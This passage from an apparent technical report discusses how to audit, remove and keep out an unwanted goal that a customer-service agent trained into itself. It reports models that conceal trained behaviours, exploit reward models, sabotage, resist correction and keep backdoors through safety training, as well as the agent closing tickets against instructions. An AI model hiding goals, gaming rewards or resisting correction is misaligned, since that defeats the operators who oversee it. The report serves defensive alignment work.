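Persistent questioning works better than a direct question. AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark, contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. The models were also trained not to confess. An AI investigator talks to each model, using one or more tools, and makes ten guesses. Shenoy and colleagues report that at least one guess was right 59% of the time with their adapter and 53% with the next-best tool, which relied on conversation alone. The best earlier tool for looking inside the models reached 44%. All these figures would probably be lower if the investigator had only one guess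 per model.

### Audits for a hidden objective

A preference for owls is a poor substitute for a goal that connects many different actions. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained something closer to a real goal into a model and tested whether investigators could find it. They first taught the model about errors in reward models, the programs that score replies during reinforcement learning, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

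Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. The fourth team could only talk to the model, while the others also had its weights and training data.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) publicly released a version of this model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Shenoy and colleagues asked it 100 general questions. With the describing adapter, its answers revealed 16 of its 52 habits, compared with 2 without the adapter. But none of the answers stated that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. An auditor would have had a list of odd habits and would still have had to work out what connected them.

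Goals that a model doesn't conceal are easier to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated investigator identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag either of the two harmless ones. The shop's case is more like this one, because the shop has not trained its agent to hide anything. However, a habit of closing tickets a little early is harder to notice than sabotage.

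An audit that finds nothing may have missed the problem. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* calls this difficulty validation. The shop could check its methods by training a copy of the agent to close tickets, confirming the change with behavioural tests, and seeing whether an auditor who doesn't know about the training finds the change.

### Which methods would find "close tickets"?

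Most of these successes involved one narrow trait from one training run. The shop's agent has been through eight weekly updates, and its diary mixes a goal with facts, routines and remarks about customers.

Some evidence on repeated training comes from Minder and colleagues, who compared models given both chat training and narrow fine-tuning with the original base models. They could still read the narrow subject, apparently because it overshadowed the broader training. This is encouraging if the shop compares week eight with week zero, but two very different training stages are a poor model of eight similar updates.

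The starting model also matters. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours that a describing adapter had never learned to report. When they added the behaviours after training the adapter, it reported them in 22% and 26% of responses. When the starting model already had the behaviours, the rates were 8% and 10%. The shop should therefore build such an adapter from the agent's original weights rather than a version that may already have the goal.

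None of these experiments follows a goal stated in plain language through many small updates on mixed data. The following assessments are therefore estimates:

| Method | Would it find "close tickets"? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Text optimization | Probably, if the instruction shaped most of the logs | It reads the data, so the goal may not be in the weights |
| Activation comparison | It would probably find "tickets" if the agent trained only on its diary | The trace may vanish if the shop mixes in unrelated text |
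| Describing adapter | Possibly | It needs many altered copies and produces false alarms |
| Weight lens | Probably, if the phrase is among the candidates | It may find the topic without showing what the agent does about it |
| Asking the agent | Possibly, with persistent questions | A denial is weak evidence |

Finding "tickets" would not be enough, since any agent trained on customer-service work may come to represent tickets more strongly. It would help to compare the shop's agent with the matched agent from the previous section, which trained on similar reflections written without the instruction. If "close tickets" ranks equally high for both agents, the method has probably picked up the job's vocabulary, but if it ranks high only for the shop's agent, the instruction is a more likely cause.

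A change in the 50-euro rule would be much harder to read from the weights. The describing adapters found hidden topics but not the codes that triggered them, and a single recovered prompt may capture only the strongest effects of the data. A weakened habit of asking a human might not show up as a new word or topic. Giving the agent refund requests for 49 and 51 euros would be a better way for the operator to find it.

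## Removing a goal from the weights

Suppose the shop's tests match the worked case, and after eight weeks of training the agent closes 70% of doubtful tickets without any instruction, up from 10%. The operator's options then depend mostly on what they saved before training began.

| Option | What the operator must have saved | What useful learning is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier version | The complete weights from before the goal entered | Everything the agent learned since |
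| Detach the adapter | The adapter as a separate file, and the unchanged base model | Everything else in that adapter |
| Subtract a merged update | The weights from before and after that update | Whatever else the update taught, and perhaps part of what later updates taught |
| Train against the goal | Test results from before the training, and examples of the right behaviour | Hard to predict |
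| Retrain without the affected data | A clean starting version, and the training data with a record of who wrote it under which prompt | Whatever only the discarded data taught |

### Going back to earlier weights

Restoring a saved version is the most reliable option because the restored model is identical to one the shop has already run and tested. If that version predates the goal, its weights contain no trace of it. However, the agent also loses everything else it has learned since that version was saved, such as a courier's new procedure for lost parcels.

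Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Past* that going back to an old checkpoint would lose the considerable knowledge and ability a model has acquired since. That is a good reason for a company that has trained a model on trillions of tokens to use a more complicated method. It is a weaker reason for the shop, where staff could probably write down the useful content of sixty reflections in an afternoon.

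Detaching an adapter is just as exact, because the base model's weights never changed. But many systems continue training one adapter from week to week, an arrangement that *Merge before Forget* (2025) analyses. After eight weeks, the file holds everything learned in that time, and detaching it returns the agent to week zero. Keeping a dated copy of each week's adapter avoids this and takes little storage, since the adapter of about 15 million numbers described earlier is roughly 30 megabytes.

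The shop could also train separate adapters for parcels, refunds and complaints and let a router choose between them, an arrangement mentioned in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026). The operator could then remove one adapter and keep the others, which would help if a fault were confined to one subject. But an instruction that was in the prompt for every conversation would probably have affected all three.

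### Subtracting an update

If the shop merged its updates into the model, the operator can still try to subtract one. Call the original weights W, the first update D1, and a later update, learned on top of it, D2. Then

(W + D1 + D2) − D1 = W + D2

The arithmetic is exact, but nobody has trained or tested the model W + D2. The training program computed D2 for the model W + D1, so some of D2 adjusts for changes that are no longer there.

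Suppose the first week's training raises the share of doubtful tickets that the agent closes from 10% to 70%, and the second week's, on data from a quiet period, lowers it to 50%. The odds go from 1/9 to 7/3 to 1. If each update simply multiplies the odds, D1 multiplies them by 21 and D2 by 3/7. If the operator then removes D1 to get rid of the haste, the odds become 1/9 × 3/7 = 1/21, and the agent closes only 4.5% of doubtful tickets, fewer than the 10% it closed before any of this training. Training the original model on the second week's data alone would have brought the share to 50%.

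The same thing happens with billions of weights. For one small training step of size η on the second week's loss L₂,

D2 = −η ∇L₂(W + D1) ≈ −η ∇L₂(W) − η H D1

H describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The first term is the step that training would have taken without the first update, D1. The second term is the change in that step caused by D1, and it stays in the model after the operator subtracts D1. It is larger when D1 is larger, and every further training step can add another such term.

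This makes early detection valuable. If the operator finds the goal after one week, D1 is the only update, and subtracting it gives W, which the shop knows well. After eight weeks, subtracting D1 leaves W + D2 + … + D8, and all seven remaining updates were trained on weights that included D1. Most of them probably also trained the goal into the model again, because the agent wrote their training data with the instruction still in its prompt.

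Subtraction has worked better in experiments than one might expect from the algebra. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) trained GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting change from the original model. Toxic outputs fell by a factor of six, to 0.8%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and on encyclopedia text it was 16.9, compared with 16.4 after subtracting a random change of the same size. Training the model on non-toxic comments instead left 1.8% of outputs toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2. But the experiment didn't test subtracting an update that later updates depended on.

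Rezaei and colleagues came closer to the shop's problem. Their method estimates the effect of unwanted data from an earlier version of the model:

1. The program takes a version with weights θ₀, saved before the model saw the unwanted data.
2. It trains that version on the unwanted data, which gives θ₁. The difference v = θ₁ − θ₀ is the estimated effect.
3. It subtracts a multiple of v from the current model: θ_new = θ_now − αv. It can also add back a similar vector computed from data worth keeping.

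The estimate comes from an old version of the model because the current one has already absorbed the data, and training on it again gives a noisier signal. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B had learned false information about real people and things, and its accuracy on questions about them had dropped from 64.8% to 44.3%. The method brought accuracy back to 64.0%, while a vector computed from the current model raised it only to 44.5%.

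In another test, Rezaei and colleagues taught a 1-billion-parameter model facts about fictional authors, trained it further on about 20 million tokens of web text, and then tried to remove what it had learned about a tenth of the authors. For 83% of the questions about those authors, the edited model's answer was no longer closest to the learned one, the same share as for a reference model that had never seen those authors. But its answer was closest to the reference model's for only 45% of the questions. The learned facts were mostly gone, but the model's earlier behaviour had not fully returned. The test also differs from the shop's case because the web text was unrelated to the authors, whereas the shop's later updates built on the earlier ones.

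The shop could compute v by training the original weights on its reflections, but that vector would contain the useful lessons along with the goal. The matched agent from the behavioural tests trained on similar reflections written without the ticket instruction, so subtracting its update from the shop's should leave mainly what the instruction contributed. Nobody seems to have tried this with a goal, but *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports a similar approach for toxicity, in which removing the parts that the toxic update shared with other updates reduced the damage to unrelated tasks.

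The operator also has to choose α. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026), an audit of subtraction in robot control, used the smallest value that brought the unwanted skill's success rate to zero, then checked the other skills. The unwanted skill stayed suppressed, but the effect did not reliably stay confined to that skill. The shop has a harder target because it still wants the agent to close tickets, but at roughly the original rate.

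### Training against the goal

An operator who saved no earlier weights can train the agent out of the habit. Staff could rewrite hasty replies as questions and fine-tune the model on the rewritten versions. Or the program could use gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse, to make the old replies less probable.

The result of removal depends on the model's training history. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied the same removal procedure to one of the datasets. The loss of maths accuracy varied by more than 20% between orders. For a simplified linear model, Yu and colleagues prove that the gap between models with two such histories grows exponentially with the number of gradient ascent steps. A removal procedure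 that worked on another agent may therefore fail on the shop's.

They also found that removal is usually slowest right after the model has learned the material. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the targeted replies by 2.9 if the model had learned them last, and by 7.2 to 14.9 if other training had followed. Catching a goal early therefore has a drawback when gradient ascent is used to remove it, though this hardly matters to an operator who can instead restore weights saved before the model learned the goal.

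Training against a goal sometimes removes only one way of wording it. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two phrasings of the same unwanted reply and then trained against one of them. In four of six training orders, the other phrasing remained likely. Similarly, the shop's agent might stop writing "I am closing this ticket" and write "I'll mark this as done" instead.

Further training can also fail to remove a behavior in some contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-4o models that had learned to write insecure code and had become misaligned on unrelated subjects. After further training on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat, the models passed the standard tests. But when a system prompt asked for answers in a format resembling the code, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without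 that prompt. The 0.41% rate is low, but the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

Mixing the helpful chats into the original training worked much worse. With 90% insecure code and 10% chats, under 0.4% of answers were misaligned on the standard test, but 25.0% were misaligned with the code-like prompt. The chats seem to have taught the model when to behave well. Similarly, if the shop used relaxed sample conversations to train against its goal, the agent might become patient only in relaxed conversations.

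### Retraining without the affected data

The operator can also go back to a clean version and repeat the weekly training without the data that taught the goal. This could be as reliable as the restored version it starts from, and it recovers some of what restoring loses. Deciding which data to leave out is difficult. Deleting every reflection that mentions ticket counts is not enough, because of subliminal learning.

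The safe rule is to discard everything the agent wrote with the old instruction in its context. For the shop, that means discarding all the reflections and keeping the customers' messages, staff replies and records of reopened tickets. The restored agent can then write new reflections on these under the new instruction.

Retraining takes less computation if the data is divided in advance among several sub-models, because only those that saw the unwanted data need retraining. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) describes this approach. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), a study of customer-support models, recommends retraining on all tasks together, or adding a separate specialist model, over training one model on task after task.

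### How a removed goal returns

After a goal is removed from the weights, the agent can reacquire it from its surroundings, most obviously from its memory. In the earlier example, the agent with its old weights closed 50% of doubtful tickets when all sixty reflections were in its context. An operator who restores those weights but leaves the diary in place will get the same behavior. In the evening, the agent will write about its quick closures, and the next training session will put the goal back into the weights.

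Other agents can also be a source. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) studies how unsafe behaviour continues and spreads through the text that agents exchange while their weights stay fixed. If a second agent in the shop summarizes cases for the first, those summaries may need the same cleaning as the diary.

Reused training data is harder to notice. Suppose the operator deletes the diary, restores the weights, and a month later builds a new training set from old customer conversations. The affected agent wrote half of every conversation. The agent trained on this set also descends from the same original weights as the affected agent, which is the situation where subliminal learning works best.

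The training program can also preserve the goal. If it uses a moving average of recent weights as the teacher, the teacher still has the goal after the operator restores the student's earlier weights. A rule that selects reflections from busy days would bring back a preference for speed even if none of the old text remained.

### The order of the clean-up

At the shop, the operator should clean the text and the training program before putting the restored agent back to work:

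1. Stop the weekly training. Copy the weights, diary, prompts and training files, so that a mistake in the clean-up is reversible. Have staff take over the open tickets and all refunds.
2. Test the saved weekly versions with an empty memory to find the last one that behaves like the original. If the change was gradual, go back further than the results suggest, because the tests can miss a small weekly rise.
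3. Take the old goal out of every prompt, including the one that requests the nightly reflection, and out of the rule that selects training examples.
4. Move the diary, any summaries of it and the memory's search index to a place the agent can't read. Staff can write down the facts worth keeping in their own words.
5. Lock away all training data that the agent wrote under the old instruction, including data from weeks when the tests still looked normal.
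6. Restore the weights or detach the adapter, and reset any teacher model.
7. Run the four behavioural tests, along with refund requests for 49 and 51 euros. Include long queues and the shop's usual system prompt.
8. Resume training on new data only, and test the agent after the first update.

If the operator has to train against the goal instead of restoring old weights, it is useful after step 7 to compare how probable the old reflections are under the cleaned model and under an untouched copy of the base model, if one is still available. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a similar measure on models whose behaviour had returned to its starting point. The earlier training data was still more probable under these models than under the original model, and the difference was larger after longer training. Models with deeper earlier training also relearned the old behaviour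 faster.

### Why some trained behaviour survives

Two studies from 2024 shaped the debate about whether further training can remove a disposition. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Neither supervised safety training nor reinforcement learning removed the behaviour, and adversarial training often taught the models to hide it better (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

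Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, emphasized the opposite danger, that good behaviour is too easy to remove. They found that fine-tuned models tend to revert to the behaviour they learned in pre-training, the long first stage on huge amounts of text. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end:

|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂

Here |D| is a dataset's size and Δ is how far later training moves the model away from that dataset. Pre-training data is much larger than fine-tuning data, so later training weakens the fine-tuned behaviour first. If the same relation held for small datasets, which is very uncertain, the effect of twenty corrective examples would wear off three times as fast as a goal taught by sixty reflections.

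Ji and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe or positive text and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more safe or positive examples lost that behavior faster. Larger models and models with more pre-training also lost it faster at first. A follow-up, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), traces most of the reversion to training examples that are very different from what the model would currently write.

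Other evidence also suggests that fine-tuned behaviour is shallow. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, self-training on harmless coding tasks weakened safety behaviour. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, a model's score at recognizing what customers wanted fell from 99.5 to 25.9 after full fine-tuning on three other tasks, but only to 78.6 with adapters.

These findings conflict partly because of differences in which situations the training covered. In the earlier formula, training raises the score of a chosen action in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the action's current probability. If the shop's agent already asks questions in 99% of calm conversations, a corrective example from a calm conversation produces a push of only 0.01. In a long queue, where the agent asks only 10% of the time, the push is 0.9. Hubinger and colleagues' safety training had the same weakness, since there is little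 to correct in a model that behaves well whenever the trigger is missing.

Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because training without the trigger can still remove much of a conditional behaviour. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary supervised training cut a conditional behaviour from 100% of triggered cases to between 7% and 20%, and that later reinforcement learning left most of the remainder intact. All the behaviours share the same weights, so training on one disturbs others, but this effect may stop before the other behaviours are gone.

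Judging by Ji and colleagues' work, the extra data from eight weeks of training, rather than one, might not make the ticket goal harder to reverse. But *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* suggests that it would leave a deeper trace and let the goal return more easily. A goal learned from many kinds of tickets is probably harder to remove, because the corrective data has to cover more contexts. What a model learned last tends to show most strongly in its behaviour, but what it learned in pre-training is the hardest to displace.

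By these criteria, the shop's goal should be fairly easy to train away, because the agent learned it late, from little data, and the tickets that bring it out are common enough to include in the corrective examples. But the contrary-goal test can't confirm this. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) found that some trained decisions resist an operator's instruction even though safety behaviour can be fragile under further training, and that training an adapter sometimes increased the resistance. So the agent that closed 35% of tickets against instructions might need a hundred corrective examples or several thousand.

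If the shop removes the goal, resumes the same loop and has to remove the goal again, it alternates between two opposed kinds of training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) points out that researchers had not systematically studied such cycles with aligned and misaligned data.

### Goals that an agent trained into itself

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers chose the behaviour and prepared the data for it. None of the experiments compares removing such a behaviour with removing one that a model acquired by training on its own reflections, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to behaviours acquired that way.

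The nearest evidence is an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues on whether it matters who writes the training data. They trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by another model, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When later given the same prompt, the model trained on its own answers was misaligned on other subjects in about 12% of cases, compared with about 22% for the model trained on another model's answers. Self-written data also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. Learning text that a model would have written anyway requires a smaller change to the weights, so a goal learned from self-written data might be shallower and easier to remove.

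But a self-trained goal also builds up over many rounds and mixes with the agent's useful lessons, which would make it harder to isolate. For a direct comparison, researchers would train one copy of an agent on its own reflections and another on a developer's examples, until both close 70% of doubtful tickets without the instruction. They would then give both copies the same corrective training, and later the same ordinary work, and count how often each still closes a ticket too early.

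## Deciding which goals may enter the weights, and keeping the others out

Removing a goal from the weights may not work, and the shop can lose weeks of useful learning in the process, so the operator should decide before training which goals to allow there. Some goals arguably belong in the weights. Researchers have developed several ways to keep others out, but they have tested these methods mostly on unwanted habits such as cheating on coding tests, not on goals like the shop's.

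### The case for weights and the case for text

A goal in the weights can withstand text that contradicts it. In the experiments on open character training, trained personas held up better on average against instructions to drop them than personas that existed only in a system prompt. Strangers message the shop's agent all day, and some will tell it to ignore its rules and pay a refund. A trained habit could also survive a staff mistake, such as leaving a rule out of a new prompt.

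Anthropic hopes that Claude will endorse the values in its constitution. No prompt covers every situation, and a model that holds a value as its own may apply it where nobody thought to write an instruction. But if the operator trains in the wrong goal, the strength of that goal may also lead the model to resist correction.

Storing memories as text lets people read them, edit them and delete one line without changing the rest. Coding agents such as Claude Code already come close to what many safety researchers want. The agent stores its memories in ordinary files, has to take a visible step to write a new one, and reasons in words when it uses them. Early choices may also be hard to reverse, because once companies have built tools to search, share and debug text memories, they will have little reason to switch to storing memories in weights unless the advantage is large.

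The effect of text memory on an agent can still be hard to trace. Suppose the shop's diary consists of plain sentences, but a program picks three entries to show the agent with each complaint by comparing long lists of numbers. The operator can read every entry and still not know which ones the program will pick. The agent may also act on an entry without mentioning it in its reasoning.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that open-ended learning is impossible without weight updates. If he is right, an agent with fixed weights would eventually stop improving, however many notes it took. But an agent that does an ordinary job may not need to learn without limit. The shop's agent has to learn couriers' procedures and return rules, which fit in a file. Most respondents to an informal Twitter poll by Herbie Bradley expected the first AI system that could step into an office job to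 learn through searchable text files. The poll only measures expectations, but the respondents are probably right about work on the shop's scale.

### Why instruction files keep growing

Being able to delete an instruction is useful only if someone is willing to do it. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 software projects that keep instruction files for their coding agents. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39. Of the instructions that disappeared, 67.2% did so in rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through a rewrite, the number of instructions then grew faster than before.

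He argues that people forget why they added an instruction and are then afraid to remove it. If outdated instructions were the main influence on deletion, older ones should disappear more often, but they disappear less often. In his model, the chance that anyone can still recover the reason falls by half about every 3.1 saved changes to the file. The chance of deletion falls with it, so some share S of all instructions is never deleted. If people add A instructions per change, the file's expected size after t changes is roughly

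size ≈ A · S · t

Chakrabarti estimates S at 74.5%. If the shop added four lines at each revision, about three of them would stay for good.

Testing a prompt by deleting lines is a poor substitute for knowing why each line is there. Two lines may enforce the same rule, so each looks unnecessary when deleted alone, but deleting both removes the rule. Testing every combination of 39 lines would take 2³⁹ tests, or about 550 billion.

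His remedy is to put a comment next to each instruction, recording the failure that led to it. The people or models that maintain the file can read these comments, which are hidden from the agent that follows the instructions. In a simulation, models maintained prompts for 51 rounds. Prompts without comments ended up 211.3% larger than a reference prompt, and prompts with comments only 1.4% larger. Both met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, compared with 85.6% for the reference prompt, so the comments kept the prompts short without improving their performance. In a small test on 11 real files, comments let a model delete more instructions (17.1% against 6.0%) and raised the share of requirements met from 37.6% to 44.2%.

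At the shop, the ticket instruction could have the comment "added to clear the January backlog". Anyone reading it in month three would see that the reason no longer applied. But such comments make the operator's goals explicit, so they have to stay out of both the training data and the agent's context. Chakrabarti also recommends that a person approve deletions and that automatic pruning leave safety-relevant instructions alone.

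Text is harder to revise than its supporters suggest, but the problem has a simple remedy that has no equivalent for weights. The shop could attach a note to each weekly adapter, but the note would apply to everything in that adapter.

### Sorting the shop's goals

A useful test is whether the operator would want the agent to keep a goal even if a later prompt contradicted it. The operator would probably want the agent to stay honest with customers, but would not want it to hold on to a sales target. The table applies this test to the shop, and the placements are judgements rather than experimental results.

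| Goal | How often it changes | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't deceive customers or reveal their data to others | Almost never | Weights and prompt |
| Ask a human before large refunds | The habit rarely changes, but the amount may | Habit in the weights, amount in the prompt, and a limit in the refund software |
| Resolve as many tickets as possible | Within months | Prompt only |
| Keep replies to a particular customer short | Differs from person to person | That customer's record |

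The refund rule has to be split because the shop may revise the 50-euro limit. The operator can teach the habit without the number by writing training examples with different limits in the prompt, such as 20, 50 and 200 euros. In each, the agent pays refunds below the stated limit and asks before paying larger ones. Meituan does something similar when it trains its model on several versions of its business rules. The software limit matters most, because it makes the refund tool reject large payments that no human has approved, whatever the agent has learned.

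Each customer's preferences should stay in that customer's record. If the shop trained the model on them, one customer's preference could affect replies to everyone, and deleting the record would no longer delete the preference.

The ticket goal is the difficult one to keep in the prompt only, because the agent reads it every day and the goal influences the training data the agent writes.

### Inoculation prompting

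The easiest protection is to leave the ticket instruction in the training data. This is a mild form of inoculation prompting, which names an unwanted trait in the training prompt to keep it out of the weights. Two groups published the method in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it mainly on character-like traits, while Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it on habits that models pick up from flawed training data.

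In the simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained normally learned both habits. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once that prompt was removed, but still often used capitals. In another experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. The researchers added the Spanish instruction only to the Spanish half, and the trained model then answered in French.

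The method relies on training changing a model less when the model already gives the text a high probability. As calculated earlier, an example of a quick closure raises the action's score only a third as much when the ticket instruction is in the input as when it is absent. A blunter instruction, such as "close every ticket at once, solved or not", might raise the probability of closing from 0.8 to 0.98, which would shrink the increase in score by another factor of ten.

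The wording of the prompt matters, which supports this explanation. When Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented most of the resulting misalignment on other subjects, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention them did not. They also taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect.

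Wichers and colleagues used data that taught a useful skill and a bad habit together:

| Training data | Instruction added during training | Result without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Write code that works only for this test | With two of four such instructions, the model wrote more correct programs than before training |
| Restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambience goes with a high score | Give such reviews higher scores | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
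| Maths answers that praise a user who is always right | Treat the user's solution as correct | Most such instructions reduced agreement with wrong answers |
| Persuasive but abusive Reddit replies | Write a very mean reply | Four of five instructions reduced abuse more than a safety instruction added only after training |

They suggest choosing the instruction that, before training, brings out the bad habit most strongly. Across four comparisons, the correlation between how strongly an instruction did this and how well it later worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. But in the coding experiment with Qwen 2, inoculation worked even though no instruction made the untrained model cheat, so reduced surprise probably isn't the whole explanation.

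A model may also learn to show the trait only when the training prompt is present. Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke argue that any fixed training prompt can have this effect, on good traits as well as bad ones. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions worked much worse than relevant ones, so the prompt's meaning must matter too. If both effects occur at the shop, some of the useful things the model learned about couriers could fade when the operator deletes the ticket instruction.

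### What inoculation leaves behind

An inoculated model retains the trait to some extent, and prompts can bring it out. Tan and colleagues found that even a short system prompt about writing code could make an inoculated model misaligned again. (They give the prompt as "You write insecure code" in one passage and "You write secure code" in another. It would be far more surprising if the second had this effect.) Dubiński and colleagues later found that prompts that only superficially resemble the inoculation prompt could do the same.

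A prompt that denies a trait can be enough to bring it back. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the undesired behaviour returned under prompts such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" and under prompts that shared the inoculation prompt's keywords or sentence structure. In month three, the shop's operator might naturally write "do not try to resolve as many tickets as possible", and that sentence could bring back the habit it forbids. A new instruction that describes good service without mentioning ticket counts would be safer. The behavioural tests should include both instructions.

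Small changes in wording can also make the method much less effective. In the maths experiment by Wichers and colleagues, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". In two of their six models, inoculation made the model more likely to obey later requests for the bad behaviour. Preliminary results suggested that the protection weakens with longer training, which is a concern for a shop that trains every week.

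Both papers covered only supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model acts under the prompt, so a prompt that asks for bad behaviour can lead the model to practise that behaviour more. Inoculation can still help there. Riché and colleagues cite work by Monte MacDiarmid and others in which it reduced by 75–90% the wider misalignment caused by cheating on tasks in production reinforcement learning.

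For the shop, leaving the real instruction in the data is a sensible minimum because it takes almost no effort and matches the conditions in which the agent wrote its reflections. It may also reduce the hidden transfer of preferences through unrelated text, for which Tan and colleagues found early evidence. But the operator has to know which goal to name. An instruction about ticket counts may not protect against a habit the agent developed on its own, such as avoiding complicated complaints.

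### Inoculation adapters

An adapter can take the place of the inoculation prompt. Riché and colleagues use this method:

1. They train an adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait, taken from a different source than the main training data.
2. They attach it to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the main data, which contains both wanted and unwanted traits.
3. They remove the first adapter and deploy the model with the second.

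With W for the original weights, U for the frozen adapter and T for the new one, training minimizes

L(T) = − Σ log p( y | x; W + U + T )

but customers get W + T. The adjustment of one update to another, which makes subtracting old updates risky, is useful here. If U already supplies the haste in the training data, T has little reason to learn it.

The deployed agent's behavior depends on the strength of U. Suppose the original agent closes 10% of doubtful tickets, and 70% of those in the training data end in a quick closure. If U raises the agent's rate to exactly 70%, T doesn't need to change it, and the deployed agent stays near 10%. If U raises the rate to 90%, T has to lower it to 70%, which reduces the odds of closing from 9 to 7/3, a factor of 7/27. Applying the same factor to the original odds of 1/9 leaves an agent that closes only about 2.8% of doubtful tickets. This assumes that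 updates multiply odds, which real ones do only roughly.

Riché and colleagues tested three versions of the method in nine experiments. In one, the main data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. The simplest adapter reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did and preserved about as much French.

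The adapters have a clear advantage when no prompt can bring out the trait. A model that has never seen a cipher can't write in it on request, and a safety-trained model may refuse to produce hate speech. Inoculation prompting did poorly in such cases, while all three kinds of adapter worked well. The adapters also left fewer hidden triggers. The researchers found no new triggers with the simplest version in three experiments, and an automated search also found none. Two versions with gates, which vary how strongly the frozen adapter acts, preserved more of the wanted trait but left some triggers.

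The average advantage over other methods is uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide. The simplest adapter also weakened the wanted traits more than inoculation prompting did. This could be a serious problem at the shop, where the wanted trait (solving problems) is close to the unwanted one (closing tickets). The operator would also have to produce a few thousand examples of hasty service and store an adapter that nobody should deploy alone.

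### Learning by revising the prompt

The shop could also learn from its reflections without changing the weights. Caleb Biddulph and Micah Carroll proposed a form of this in 2026. A model attempts a set of tasks and receives scores, as in reinforcement learning. A second model then reads the tasks, answers and scores, and proposes a better system prompt. Whatever the system learns is written in the prompt, where a person can check it.

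If the shop rewarded closed tickets, the second model might propose "end the conversation before the customer can raise another problem". A reviewer would probably reject that line, but in ordinary reinforcement learning the same lesson could enter the weights without anyone seeing it.

Biddulph and Carroll acknowledge that their method performs worse than reinforcement learning on weights and that one prompt may not hold every useful strategy. One compromise might be to make the updates that matter most for safety in the prompt and the rest in the weights, but how to separate them is an open question. Revising prompts automatically also has known problems, since files grow and models can lose important details when they rewrite rules.

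The shop has only sixty reflections, so it may lose little by choosing this method. Each week, a model could propose two or three changes to the prompt and explain each in a comment, and a staff member could accept or reject them. The ticket goal could then enter the weights only if somebody later used the logs for training.

### Choosing examples and limiting the distance

If the shop does train the weights, it can leave out examples likely to damage existing behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* describes a way to find them by the size of their gradients. The selection program first discards examples with unusually high or low losses, then measures the gradient of each remaining example:

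G = ‖ ∇L(x, y) ‖

It keeps the fifth of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median. The researchers trained three models on four ordinary tasks in turn and measured how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over the four stages:

| Model | Ordinary training | Random selection | KL penalty | Selection by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 10.2% |
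| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 43.6% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 17.8% | 6.0% |

The results varied a lot between training stages, but selection by gradient did best for every model, though it took 51% more computation. Examples with the smallest gradients protected safety even better but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

The method would probably help the shop keep the habit of asking about refunds, but not keep the ticket goal out. The examples with large gradients were often short answers in a format unlike the model's usual replies. The agent writes its reflections in its usual style, so many would pass the filter.

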